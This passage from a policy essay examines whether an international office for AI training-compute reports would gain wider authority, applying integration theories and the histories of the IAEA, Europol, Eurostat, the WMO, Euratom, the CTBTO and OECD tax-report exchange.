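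Current cooperation on AI looks most like spill-around. The testing institutes' network, the US-China incident channel and the working groups planned under the San Francisco Declaration cover overlapping subjects, but governments have not put them under one body or given any of them power over its members. A compute office could easily become another separate arrangement without such power.

### Governments that delegate what serves them

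Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, thinks that Haas mistook the governments' own choices for a process that carried them along. His theory, liberal intergovernmentalism, explains each agreement in three steps. Each government first forms its aims from domestic interests, mostly economic ones. Governments then bargain, and the one that can most easily do without a deal gets the best terms. Finally, they choose institutions that will hold the others to their promises. On this account, a common body gains power because the leading governments want it to.

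The United States would have a very strong position in such a bargain over compute. American companies control most of the world's AI computing power, so the other members would need American reports more than the US government needed theirs. The US government has no federal threshold of its own, so it would give up little by accepting common counting rules, and it could refuse to discuss a common threshold whatever the officials in the office thought about the gaps in their records.

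Moravcsik is especially sceptical about the influence of international staff. *A New Statecraft* (Moravcsik, 1998) notes that almost all scholars believe these officials can decide the outcome of negotiations, but finds that the supporting studies tend to be anecdotal and lack controls. A case study may show that governments adopted a Commission proposal, but a government might otherwise have proposed the same thing a month later. Moravcsik's *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* sets two conditions for real influence. Governments must lack information or ideas they need to reach a deal that would benefit them all, and international officials must have privileged access to that information or those ideas.

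In trade talks, the conditions will often not be met, because the large governments have plenty of experts. A compute office could meet them more easily, because few ministries employ people who can tell a plausible utilisation figure from an implausible one. If all ten governments sent their reports to the office and each could see only its own, only the staff would see all the reports. Moravcsik's argument is therefore less reassuring here than for trade, unless the members design the exchange so that they all receive the same records.

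In *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, Moravcsik (1994) doubts that cooperation weakens governments at all. He criticises theories that treat each state as a single actor, because international agreements can strengthen ministers against their parliaments and other domestic opponents. A ministry that has failed to get an audit law through parliament might welcome a common audit rule, which it can present as an international commitment. Power over the country's AI developers would then have moved from its legislature to its executive, rather than to an international body.

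### Staff who know more than their masters

Principal-agent theory, which comes from economics, deals with cases where one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to act for it. The agent knows more about the job and may have other aims. When a car owner hires a mechanic, for example, a second opinion costs the owner money, so the mechanic has some room to do unnecessary repairs. An international office has several principals, its member governments, and its staff have even more room to pursue their own aims if those governments disagree about whether the office has exceeded its instructions.

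In *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, Schmitter (2002) applies this reasoning to the EU. Its member governments do not trust one another to keep agreements, so they need an independent agent to monitor and sometimes enforce them. They are also wary of that agent, so they divide its tasks among several bodies, place controls on each, and give it little authority over taxation and security.

Staff can gain influence in this way even if their mandate never changes. Suppose the compute office receives 400 reports a year and may only "draw members' attention to discrepancies". Its analysts could flag every report that differs from the cloud provider's records by more than 10 per cent, or only those that differ by more than 40 per cent. Either choice fits the mandate. If 120 reports exceed the lower limit and 15 exceed the higher one, the choice determines whether the companies that filed the other 105 must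 answer questions. Governments that see only the flagged reports can't easily judge whether the analysts chose well.

Distrust can give governments a reason to delegate authority as well as a reason to withhold it. Governments that suspected one another of hiding training runs would have a strong motive to agree on audits, but much less reason to let the auditor punish anybody, since each could be the next one found at fault. The comparison with Europe is limited because, according to Schmitter, EU governments trust one another not to use force and so worry less about whether a neighbour gains more from a deal than they do. The United States and China have no such trust, and each would ask what the other could learn from an audit.

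### Public resistance and Haas's retreat

The early neofunctionalists paid little attention to voters. They assumed a "permissive consensus", in which most people vaguely approved of European integration and left the details to others. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue that international governance is social as well as functional, an approach known as postfunctionalism. Shared rule has practical benefits but limits a community's self-rule, and people who understand their national identity as exclusive tend to see shared rule as foreign imposition.

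If they are right, a step's visibility matters more than its technical difficulty. Hardly any voters will hear about a rule on synthetic data. Foreign inspectors in a domestic data centre would make the news, and so would an international finding that led a government to halt a well-known company's next model. Public feeling could also favour more cooperation. Schmitter expects citizens to mobilise both for and against integration once they notice its effects. After a serious AI accident abroad, voters might demand inspections of foreign developers but reject inspections of domestic ones.

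Events had already damaged the original theory by the time Haas gave it up. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew France from the European Community's meetings for several months, in the "empty chair crisis", and economic interdependence did not prevent him. Growth then slowed in the 1970s, and governments became more defensive. Haas conceded that he had neglected the world outside Europe, and in 1975 he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. He concluded that scholars should study interdependence in general instead.

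European integration sped up again in the mid-1980s, and in 2004 Haas wrote that revised versions of the theory were "no longer obsolescent". These versions drop the claim that spillover is automatic. They explain where pressure for further integration comes from and list the conditions under which governments give in to it.

Governments may refuse the first step in technical cooperation because they foresee the later ones. In the negotiations that led to the EU's 1997 Amsterdam Treaty, several governments saw benefits in letting the EU handle external trade in services. Some feared that the Commission would then use this power to regulate services inside their own countries, and refused partly for that reason. A government could likewise refuse to agree on rules for counting AI compute if it expected them to lead to foreign auditors.

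### Where the chain would stop

Each theory suggests a different stopping point. These are inferences from the theories' assumptions, as none of the theorists made predictions about compute reports.

| Theory | Likely stopping point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | After counting rules, for this office | Thresholds and audits are separate tasks and would go to other bodies |
| Neofunctionalism in its 1958 form | None | Each step creates a need for the next |
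| Neofunctionalism with Haas's later conditions | Before audits | Audits touch on military capacity, and the members are very unequal |
| Liberal intergovernmentalism | Before common thresholds | The United States has the strongest position and no federal threshold |
| Postfunctionalism | Before audits by foreigners | This is the first step that many voters would notice |
| Principal-agent theory | Before consequences | Governments want to check one another but not to be punished |

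Liberal intergovernmentalism fits the present best, because no group of governments that includes the United States has agreed even on a common threshold. But its prediction depends on American policy and could change quickly. If Congress adopted a federal threshold, the US government might want other countries to adopt the same one, so that the burden did not fall only on American companies. Governments could then move a step closer to wider political authority without any pressure from an international office.

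Unlike the other theories, principal-agent theory predicts a limit only on the growth of formal powers. The staff could still influence consequences by choosing which discrepancies to report.

### What AI governance writers expect

Some writers on AI expect technical cooperation to survive without spreading to other areas. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) starts from the distinction between "high politics", which covers security and national survival, and "low politics", which covers trade and technical matters. It draws on Tom Casier's 2020 study of EU-Russia relations, in which trade, energy and educational exchanges remained cooperative while security relations deteriorated.

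Max takes a psychological explanation from Casier. Engineers and traders who deal with each other every week think about particular contracts and faults. Political leaders have less direct contact and think of the other side in general terms, as a rival or a threat. Good experiences among engineers and traders rarely change how leaders see the other side. Conflict between leaders can spread to engineers, but usually only through a deliberate decision such as sanctions. Max concludes that AI governance may stay fragmented, with technical cooperation on matters such as transparency continuing "indefinitely" alongside competition between great powers.

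On this argument, American and Chinese specialists could keep refining a method for counting FLOP through several diplomatic crises without bringing their governments any closer to accepting audits. But such cooperation cannot be assumed to last indefinitely. Energy cooperation between the EU and Russia survived years of worsening security relations, but leaders ended most of it within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU banned most imports of Russian oil, and Russia cut off much of its gas supplies to the EU. Compute is also a doubtful case of low politics, since Washington already uses export controls to limit China's access to chips.

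Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and campaign groups take part in many existing AI forums, but states still have the decisive say in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out commitments, most of which are not binding. Moravcsik would expect this. It is weak evidence against Haas, however, because the forums are young and mostly produce statements of principle, which seldom create a practical need for anything further.

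Governments might also achieve the same ends without common rules. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, which had similar priorities but pursued them in different ways. To make AI decisions accountable, for instance, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC relies on human officials who authorise a system before its use, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov calls this functional equivalence and argues that it allows cooperation without a single authority.

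Accepting another government's review as good enough could work for safety frameworks, but it works less well for training compute totals. If Country A counts synthetic data and Country B does not, adding their totals of 6 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 gives a meaningless number, even if their officials respect each other's methods.

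## What happened to authority in other technical organisations

The European Community's history is a poor guide to how often technical cooperation leads to wider authority, because the Community's authority did grow. Five other bodies are a fairer test because all began with technical reports and only some gained much power later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked accounts of nuclear material, Europol passed on information about drug trafficking, and Eurostat compiled economic statistics. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) relayed weather observations, and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, kept track of western Europe's nuclear fuel. Europol, Eurostat and Euratom share the EU's institutions, so the EU's general growth may explain part of what happened to them.

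### Inspectors and undeclared uranium

The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its main inspection system rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept "comprehensive safeguards", under which they declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. A committee open to all the agency's members negotiated the model text for safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971.

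For two decades inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. In 1991 they found that Iraq, which had been under safeguards throughout, had a secret weapons programme. Over the next two years the agency's Board of Governors and its General Conference of all members made a series of decisions about checking whether states had declared everything. They asked the director general to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete, reaffirmed the right to special inspections, and demanded access to more sites in North Korea.

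In 1995 the secretariat of the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed two sets of measures, one under its existing legal authority and one that required new authority. The second set became the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and routine access to more places, but it binds only states that accept it. Most states have accepted it, but some, such as Brazil, have long declined.

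There is still dispute over whether Iraq led governments to give the agency new authority or only led the agency to use authority it already had. Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends the second reading. She points out that INFCIRC/153 covers "all" relevant material, and that its negotiators rejected a proposal to confine inspections to what a state had reported. Rockwood worked in the agency's legal office for 28 years and was defending a position she had helped to build, but the drafting history supports her. On this reading, the agency had a power that it left largely unused for 20 years. A compute treaty that told an office to ensure the reporting of all large training runs might also give that office a power that goes largely unused for years.

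The next change, which no scandal prompted, let the secretariat relax some routine checks once it was satisfied that a state had hidden nothing. It could, for instance, visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times. It made this judgement by looking at the state as a whole, using all the relevant information it had. The board "took note" of this framework in 2002, a neutral phrase that does not mean approval. In 2010 the secretariat planned to extend the framework, by then called the state-level concept, to every state. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), the agency had used so many names for its reforms that some governments were unsure whether the names all meant the same thing.

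Russia challenged the concept in 2012. *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (Berdennikov, 2014) sets out its objections. The type of facility and the amount of material had determined how often inspectors came, so the same rule applied to friends and rivals. Under the new concept, the secretariat would decide this separately for each state, partly using information from other governments. Berdennikov accepted that the secretariat could use such information but insisted that it "remains a technical body". He feared that intelligence services would turn its safeguards department into "their branch", and wanted the secretariat to disclose where outside information came from and defend it before the board. He also called some of the secretariat's criteria subjective, such as how well a state cooperates with the agency.

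Russia had other motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that it had reportedly complained of double standards because the agency had treated Iran more harshly than South Korea over unreported work. Hibbs (2020) wrote that Washington and Moscow had been drifting apart on nuclear verification for about a decade.

The secretariat responded with an 11-page report in 2013 and one of more than 60 pages in 2014, after seven rounds of consultations. It promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and that political considerations would play no part. In 2014 the General Conference adopted a resolution by consensus that also required the state's agreement on practical arrangements for field inspections. The concept remained in place, but governments supervised it more closely.

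A compute office would face the same choice between checking every developer by a fixed rule, which is predictable and therefore easier to evade, and checking the developers it distrusts more closely. The second method probably catches more violations, but governments whose companies are checked more closely will ask whose information made the office suspicious.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) report that the search for a single institution faded within a year. They expect a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping bodies with no one in charge. It would let governments choose different partners for different tasks, but it would also leave gaps between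 the bodies and tempt governments to take each dispute to the body most likely to favour them.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage still favours creating such an agency. He wants it to have access to chip supply chains and the largest data centres, and a reputation for establishing facts impartially. He thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear technology because advanced chipmaking depends on two companies, TSMC and its machine supplier ASML, while nine countries have nuclear weapons.

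*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that chips are not like uranium. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and few can obtain either. The concentration of chipmaking is temporary, smugglers have already brought advanced chips to China, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Trained models are software, which anyone can copy. The commentary also argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

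Much of this argument concerns keeping a technology from others. A reporting system only has to count chips, which is easier, but the count is harder to interpret than a count of nuclear material. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures are fairly stable because they depend on physics. There is no similarly stable figure for chips, because a smaller stock can do the same work over a longer time, and the amount of work needed for a given result keeps falling.

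Take 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40 per cent utilisation. They would need about eight years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors might safely ignore them. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of three every year, then after five years it would take:

10^26 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The same chips could do that in 12 days. Nuclear inspectors have never faced a change like this in what they count.

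Even with a perfect count of nuclear material, the IAEA could not punish violations itself, as Iran's case shows. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, recalls that whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret programme and IAEA inspectors then found violations, which the agency had to refer to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, then a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's programme and allowed extensive inspections. The United States left that agreement in 2018. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing the country the next day, and the United States later struck the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow.

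Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions, but they did not prevent the attacks. Inspectors could measure enrichment, but they could not determine whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon. Even Israel and the United States apparently disagreed about this. He expects similar trouble with AI. An agency might monitor the ten largest data centres and still miss a company that had switched off an important safety feature. The Iran agreement aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours.

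Wasil is less gloomy, arguing that inspectors supply facts governments need even when they disagree about what to do. For example, the chemical weapons inspectorate found Syria in violation and suspended its privileges in 2021, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stricter measures in the Security Council.

The IAEA offers little precedent for overseeing the countries that matter most for compute. Its comprehensive safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept only limited, voluntary inspections. Most of the world's AI chips belong to American companies, and China is their main rival, so a compute agency would have to start with the countries that correspond to the nuclear powers.

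### Europol's data and the law that followed

Europol began work in 1994 as the Europol Drugs Unit, an office in The Hague where police officers from the member states exchanged information about traffickers. It had no central database of personal data and could not arrest anyone. Governments added smuggling of nuclear material, illegal immigration networks and stolen vehicles to its remit in 1995, and human trafficking in 1996. A convention that every member state ratified turned the unit into Europol, which became fully operational in 1999. Traffickers commit other kinds of crime too, so an office that could discuss only drugs was awkward to use. This, rather than any single scandal, explains the expansion, much as neofunctionalists would expect.

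Europol's power over data grew as national police forces sent it ever larger datasets, which included information on people with no known link to any crime. Europol's founding regulation required it to sort people into categories, such as suspects and witnesses, before using their data in certain ways. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry in 2019 and reprimanded Europol in September 2020 for storing large volumes of unsorted data. According to Privacy-Web, The Guardian reported that Europol's whole database held at least four petabytes.

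On 3 January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) ordered Europol to sort new data within six months of receiving them and existing data within twelve months, or erase them. According to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022), Europol objected that this would harm its ability to analyse large datasets for national police, and the EU's home affairs commissioner called the potential risk "huge".

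Five months later, on 8 June, the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, amended the regulation. The amendment let Europol process large datasets in specific cases and let member states retroactively authorise it to keep processing data they had already sent. The supervisor said in *Amended Europol Regulation weakens data protection supervision* (EDPS, 2022) that these were the same datasets he had ordered Europol to delete, and that the amendment would make his order ineffective.

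The European Data Protection Supervisor sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2023 without ruling on whether the amendment was lawful. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023), lawmakers had changed the rules he enforces but not his powers, so the amendment did not directly concern him. In May 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the higher court, recommended reversing that decision and sending the case back for a ruling on its substance. Such advice is not binding (Riehle, *AG*, 2025).

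Europol was already handling the member states' data in this way when a supervisor found the practice unlawful, and lawmakers then changed the law to fit it. This is the reverse of the order the IAEA followed after Iraq. The member states had sent the data and wanted it analysed, so they had little reason to side with the supervisor.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed to expand Europol again, doubling its staff and widening its data powers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*). According to Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, member states currently have to supply "necessary" information, which leaves them some choice. For one of Europol's services, the draft would require "any data" relating to the crimes it covers. Europol could also exchange data with private companies on all those crimes instead of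 a few. The supervisor and the European Parliament would keep much the same powers over Europol, but member governments would lose the right to appoint and dismiss its director.

Parliament and the governments still have to agree to this. Even if they do, Europol would be unable to run its own investigations, 32 years after the drugs unit opened. National police would still open the cases and make the arrests.

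### Statistics with fines attached

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, began in 1953 as a small statistical service of the Coal and Steel Community. Its figures gained legal weight in the 1990s, because EU treaties limited government deficits to 3 per cent of GDP and governments had to report them to Brussels. Eurostat could question the reported figures but had little power to check the underlying data.

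In 2004 Greece revised its 2003 deficit from 1.7 to 4.6 per cent of GDP. Further checks showed that it had understated its deficits for years, including those it had used to qualify for the euro. The European Commission asked for powers to audit national accounts. Governments refused, and in 2005 agreed only to limited visits to discuss methods.

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 per cent of GDP rather than the 3.7 per cent its predecessor had forecast. By the following May the other euro countries were lending Greece tens of billions of euros, and the fear of default had spread to Portugal and Ireland. In July 2010 the Council gave Eurostat much of the power it had refused to grant five years earlier, including the right to inspect the accounts of public bodies when Eurostat suspected serious problems.

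A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for euro countries that misreport their deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence. The Commission investigates and recommends a fine, and the euro governments other than the accused vote on it. They fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 for false figures on health spending in the Valencia region, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg. Spain's fine was lenient, at less than 1 per cent of the maximum. But Eurostat, which began by adding up coal and steel output, could now send auditors to examine regional accounts, and their findings could lead to a fine.

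National statistical offices still compile the figures, and governments still decide what to spend, subject to the EU's deficit rules.

Eurostat's history is the closest precedent for the path neofunctionalists might predict for compute, from counting rules to consequences. But that path took more than fifty years, and governments refused the crucial step after the first scandal. The second scandal was different because false Greek figures had become expensive for other countries. A false training total might not be, and other governments could treat it as one company's offence unless the unreported model caused damage abroad.

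### Weather reports without inspectors

Weather services have exchanged observations through an international body since 1873, and the World Meteorological Organization took over that work in the early 1950s. In 1963 its members set up the World Weather Watch, which links national stations, satellites and forecasting centres. The United States and the Soviet Union both contributed to it throughout the rest of the Cold War.

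When some European weather services began to sell their data, others feared that free exchange would break down. Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) settled the dispute in 1995 by naming a set of essential data that everyone shares freely and letting each country put conditions on the rest. In 2021 they enlarged the free set and agreed on a minimum network of observing stations. Members committed to these rules, but under the WMO's convention they need only do their utmost to carry them out. A member that finds a technical requirement impracticable must tell the secretary-general why. The WMO does not fine members for missing observations and has no inspectors to check for them.

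The World Meteorological Organization probably does not need enforcement powers to get honest weather data. False temperature reports soon conflict with neighbours' readings, satellite images and forecasting models, and the country that sends them gets worse forecasts for its own territory. Compute reports give governments no similar reason to be honest, and they are harder to check. A false FLOP total does not disrupt anyone else's training run, and checking it may require access to the model's weights.

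### Euratom's great expectations

Jean Monnet, who had inspired the Coal and Steel Community, expected atomic energy to do more for European unity than the common market. Six countries founded Euratom in 1957 and gave it unusual powers from the start. Its inspectors may enter any site with civil nuclear material and see any relevant document. Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use, and it can put a company that breaks the rules under outside administration for up to four months. It did this to a German fuel plant at Lingen in 1990, after uranium left without proper records.

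Euratom did not gain the wider authority Monnet had hoped for. A report for its founders set a target of 15,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1967, but the six countries fell far short. Oil stayed cheap, France wanted independence for its military programme, and each large country preferred to develop its own reactor industry. Governments kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whether to build nuclear power stations and which designs to buy.

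Euratom adopted common nuclear safety rules in 2009 and strengthened them in 2014, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, but national regulators still license the reactors. Its early history shows that an organisation doesn't necessarily gain authority because its subject is important, since few subjects seemed as important as atomic energy in 1957. It also shows that an office can keep intrusive inspection powers for decades without gaining a say over the industry it inspects.

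### Seventy-six organisations on a scale from zero to one

Five histories are too few to establish a general pattern. The largest systematic record, Hooghe (2017), covers 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. It defines political authority as the power to make collective decisions that members recognise a duty to obey, and it scores delegation and pooling separately, each from 0 to 1.

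For delegation, Hooghe and colleagues examine how independent of governments the bodies are that set the agenda, take the final decision and settle disputes. They do this for six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that do not pay, and making policy. They then average the results. For pooling, they start from the voting rule and reduce the score if states can escape the outcome:

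Pooling score for a decision = voting rule × bindingness × ratification

The voting rule scores 0 if each state decides alone, 0.33 for unanimity, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a simple majority. Binding decisions keep the full score, conditionally binding decisions keep three-quarters of it, and non-binding decisions keep a quarter. The score falls further if national parliaments or governments must ratify the decision. Here is how the formula would score four ways for governments to revise a common compute threshold.

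| Rule for revising the threshold | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, but only as a recommendation | 1 × 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 |
| Unanimity, binding on all | 0.33 × 1 × 1 | 0.33 |
| Supermajority, binding only on states that ratify | 0.66 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Supermajority, binding on all without ratification | 0.66 × 1 × 1 | 0.66 |

A majority vote on a recommendation scores lower than a unanimous decision that binds, which seems right, since a government can ignore the first.

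Authority grew modestly on average. Among 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, mean delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and mean pooling from 0.29 to 0.35, with most of the increase after 1992. In the full sample of 76 organisations, delegation increased in 44, decreased in 5 and did not change in 27. Pooling increased in 37, decreased in 12 and did not change in 27.

States are much more willing to let independent bodies propose decisions than make them. The average delegation score is 0.24 for setting the agenda and 0.05 for final decisions. The WMO is a rare exception. Its Executive Council has a formal vote at the final stage, although the Council's members, the heads of weather services, do not sit as their governments' delegates. Yet the WMO has little power over its member states, so a body's formal score can differ greatly from its power in practice.

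Hooghe and Marks find that organisations with one task tend to have more pooling, in which members give up their vetoes, while those with broad mandates tend to have more delegation to independent staff and courts. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets rules for shipping, takes many decisions by simple majority but gives its staff of about 300 little independent power. The West African community ECOWAS has a strong secretariat and court, but its members keep a veto over almost everything except peacekeeping. Across the 76 organisations studied, the correlation between pooling and delegation is only 0.14, so neither is a good predictor of the other.

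On this pattern, governments in a compute office should worry more about the voting rule than about ambitious staff. The rule they choose at the start may last, because high pooling usually comes from an organisation's original design. The IAEA, UNESCO and the civil aviation body ICAO are among those that pool most, and ICAO has no national veto in any of the six areas. The AI Frontiers commentary recommends ICAO over the IAEA as a model for AI, but governments could still be outvoted under the ICAO model.

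One exception to the rule about original design is an intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport, whose pooling score rose from 0.04 in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010. Haas would have expected this sort of change in a body that does routine technical work.

The evidence for spillover in general is mixed. Hooghe and colleagues find almost no link between how much delegation an organisation has and how much its delegation changes, and conclude that delegation "does not appear to feed on itself". Lenz (2018), in *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations*, proposes that authority responds to functional pressure when an organisation takes on new subjects and to political pressure when its authority becomes a matter of public debate. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *Online appendix to “A Theory of International Organization”*, argue that organisations add subjects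 more easily if their members share a sense of community. The members of an office that included both the United States and China would have little sense of community.

Inspection is not one of the six kinds of decision that the scores cover, so the Additional Protocol may hardly have changed the IAEA's score, even though it greatly extended what inspectors can ask to see. A compute office could likewise gain the right to enter data centres with almost no change in its score. Eurostat has no score of its own because it belongs to the European Commission.

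### Scandals, routine work and votes

The histories suggest that routine work and scandals produce different kinds of growth.

| Change | What set it off | Who agreed | Time from event to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europol covers more crimes, 1995–96 | No single event | All member governments | – |
| IMO treats states as accepting a rule change unless they object, from 1972 | Ratification had become slow as membership grew | Member states | – |
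| IAEA assesses states as a whole | Proposals by its staff | The board took note | – |
| IAEA's Additional Protocol | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | The board, then each state for itself | 6 years |
| Eurostat's audit powers | Greece's new deficit figures, 2009 | The Council | 9 months |
| Europol may keep unsorted data | The supervisor's order, January 2022 | Parliament and the Council | 5 months |

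Through routine work, technical organisations took on new subjects, simplified their procedures and gave staff more discretion. After scandals, two gained powers to check what states had reported, but governments had to agree again before inspectors or auditors could use those powers. Europol differs because the scandal concerned its own conduct, and the new law protected that conduct. The IMO followed both patterns. It made ratification easier for practical reasons, but it had earlier taken on marine pollution rules after the oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967.

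A scandal alone was not enough to bring an organisation more authority. EU governments refused to give Eurostat audit powers in 2005, even after Greece's 2004 revision of its deficit figures. It also mattered whether other countries were harmed. Secret nuclear weapons programmes threatened other states, and the Greek deficit of 2009 led other euro countries to lend Greece money, while the 2004 revision was mostly an embarrassment. These few cases may also exaggerate the importance of scandals, because historians are more likely to remember a crisis that led to reform than one that changed nothing.

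Staff still influenced what happened after a crisis. IAEA officials drafted the measures that became the Additional Protocol, and the Commission had asked for audit powers years before governments were ready to grant them. If inspectors find a large training run that a member state failed to report, governments may be in a hurry, and the first proposal they consider could well be one that a technical office wrote earlier, when nobody wanted it.

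## Rules that confine shared data to technical uses

Governments that exchange training-run reports may want to keep the technical office from gaining wider powers and to stop one another from misusing the data. For example, a ministry that receives a foreign company's total training compute for safety reasons could pass the figure to trade officials or spies. Negotiators in other fields have written rules for both problems.

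### A data centre that does not name the cause

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs a nearly complete monitoring system. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, others detect sound waves in the sea and air, and others sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. They all send their data to the CTBTO's International Data Centre.

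Computers and analysts at the centre work out when and where each event happened. They apply standard criteria to screen out events that look like earthquakes or seem to have other non-nuclear causes, and publish a number showing how well each event fits the criteria. Under the treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023), final judgements on the nature of any event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties".

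Other provisions help governments make that judgement. Every member has equal access to all raw and processed data. A government that distrusts the standard criteria can have the centre apply different ones at no cost, and the result counts as that government's product. The staff therefore lack the advantage they would have if they alone saw every report. They still influence what governments notice, because a ministry with two analysts will probably look first at the events that the standard screening did not remove.

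A dispute in February 2026 showed how the rule works. The United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that a US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 explosion, with "very little possibility" of another explanation. China called the allegation entirely unfounded. In a CTBTO statement (2026), Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said its system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the system can identify a nuclear test, so nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

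Floyd supplied the measurements and left any accusation to Washington, which is how the protocol is meant to work. But journalists reported his answer as a failure to confirm the American claim, so his refusal to judge still had some political effect. The dispute also remained unresolved. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force.

A compute office could work in a similar way. It could report that a developer declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP while its cloud provider's records suggest 1.2 × 10^26, give the margin of error for each figure, and let every member run its own test on them. Equal access would be harder to arrange than for seismic data, because most seismic readings contain few commercial secrets, while a training total can reveal a company's spending and plans.

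Article II of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) requires a state to use data it receives in confidence "exclusively in connection with its rights and obligations under this Treaty". Article IV confines verification to the treaty's subject matter, but it also lets states use their own satellites and other intelligence sources. In practice, an analyst who has seen both confidential treaty data and national intelligence cannot keep them entirely separate.

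### From bomb tests to tsunamis

The CTBTO's stations for detecting nuclear explosions also detect the earthquakes that cause tsunamis. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, member governments let the organisation share its data with tsunami warning centres. The CTBTO says it has done so since March 2005, using about 160 stations in areas of high risk. In 2010 it made an agreement with UNESCO, the UN body that coordinates tsunami warnings. *The 15th anniversary of the 'Tsunami Agreement' between UNESCO and CTBTO* (Aliaga, 2025) explains that the agreement covers real-time data for national centres that UNESCO recognises.

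By the end of 2025, 23 tsunami warning centres in 22 countries had signed up to receive the CTBTO's data, most recently Peru's, according to the organisation's *Tsunami early warning*. The data can give a centre up to three extra minutes. Each country still issues its own public warning, so this new use of the data gave the CTBTO no power over coastal evacuations.

Sharing earthquake readings for tsunami warnings was an easy case, because everyone benefits from an earlier warning and a government that shares its readings gives away almost nothing. Training-run reports might have similar uses, such as forecasting electricity demand from national totals. Most other uses would help one government or company and harm another, so consent would be harder to get.

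### Tax reports that cannot set a tax bill

Tax authorities already exchange confidential reports on large companies under a rule that carries penalties. A multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million must report its income, taxes and business activity for each country to the tax authority in its parent company's home country. That authority sends the report to the other countries where the group operates. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* counted more than 1,000 exchange relationships between pairs of jurisdictions nine months before the first exchange.

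The main worry was that governments would use a simple formula to calculate tax from the reports. Suppose a group makes a profit of €1 billion worldwide and has 30 per cent of its staff in one country, but declares only €20 million of profit there. The country's tax authority might claim 30 per cent of the total, or €300 million, as taxable profit. OECD's *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017) prohibits tax authorities from using the report to calculate a tax bill in this way. They may use it to assess whether a company is shifting profits to low-tax countries, to plan an audit and ask further questions, and, where appropriate, to compile economic statistics.

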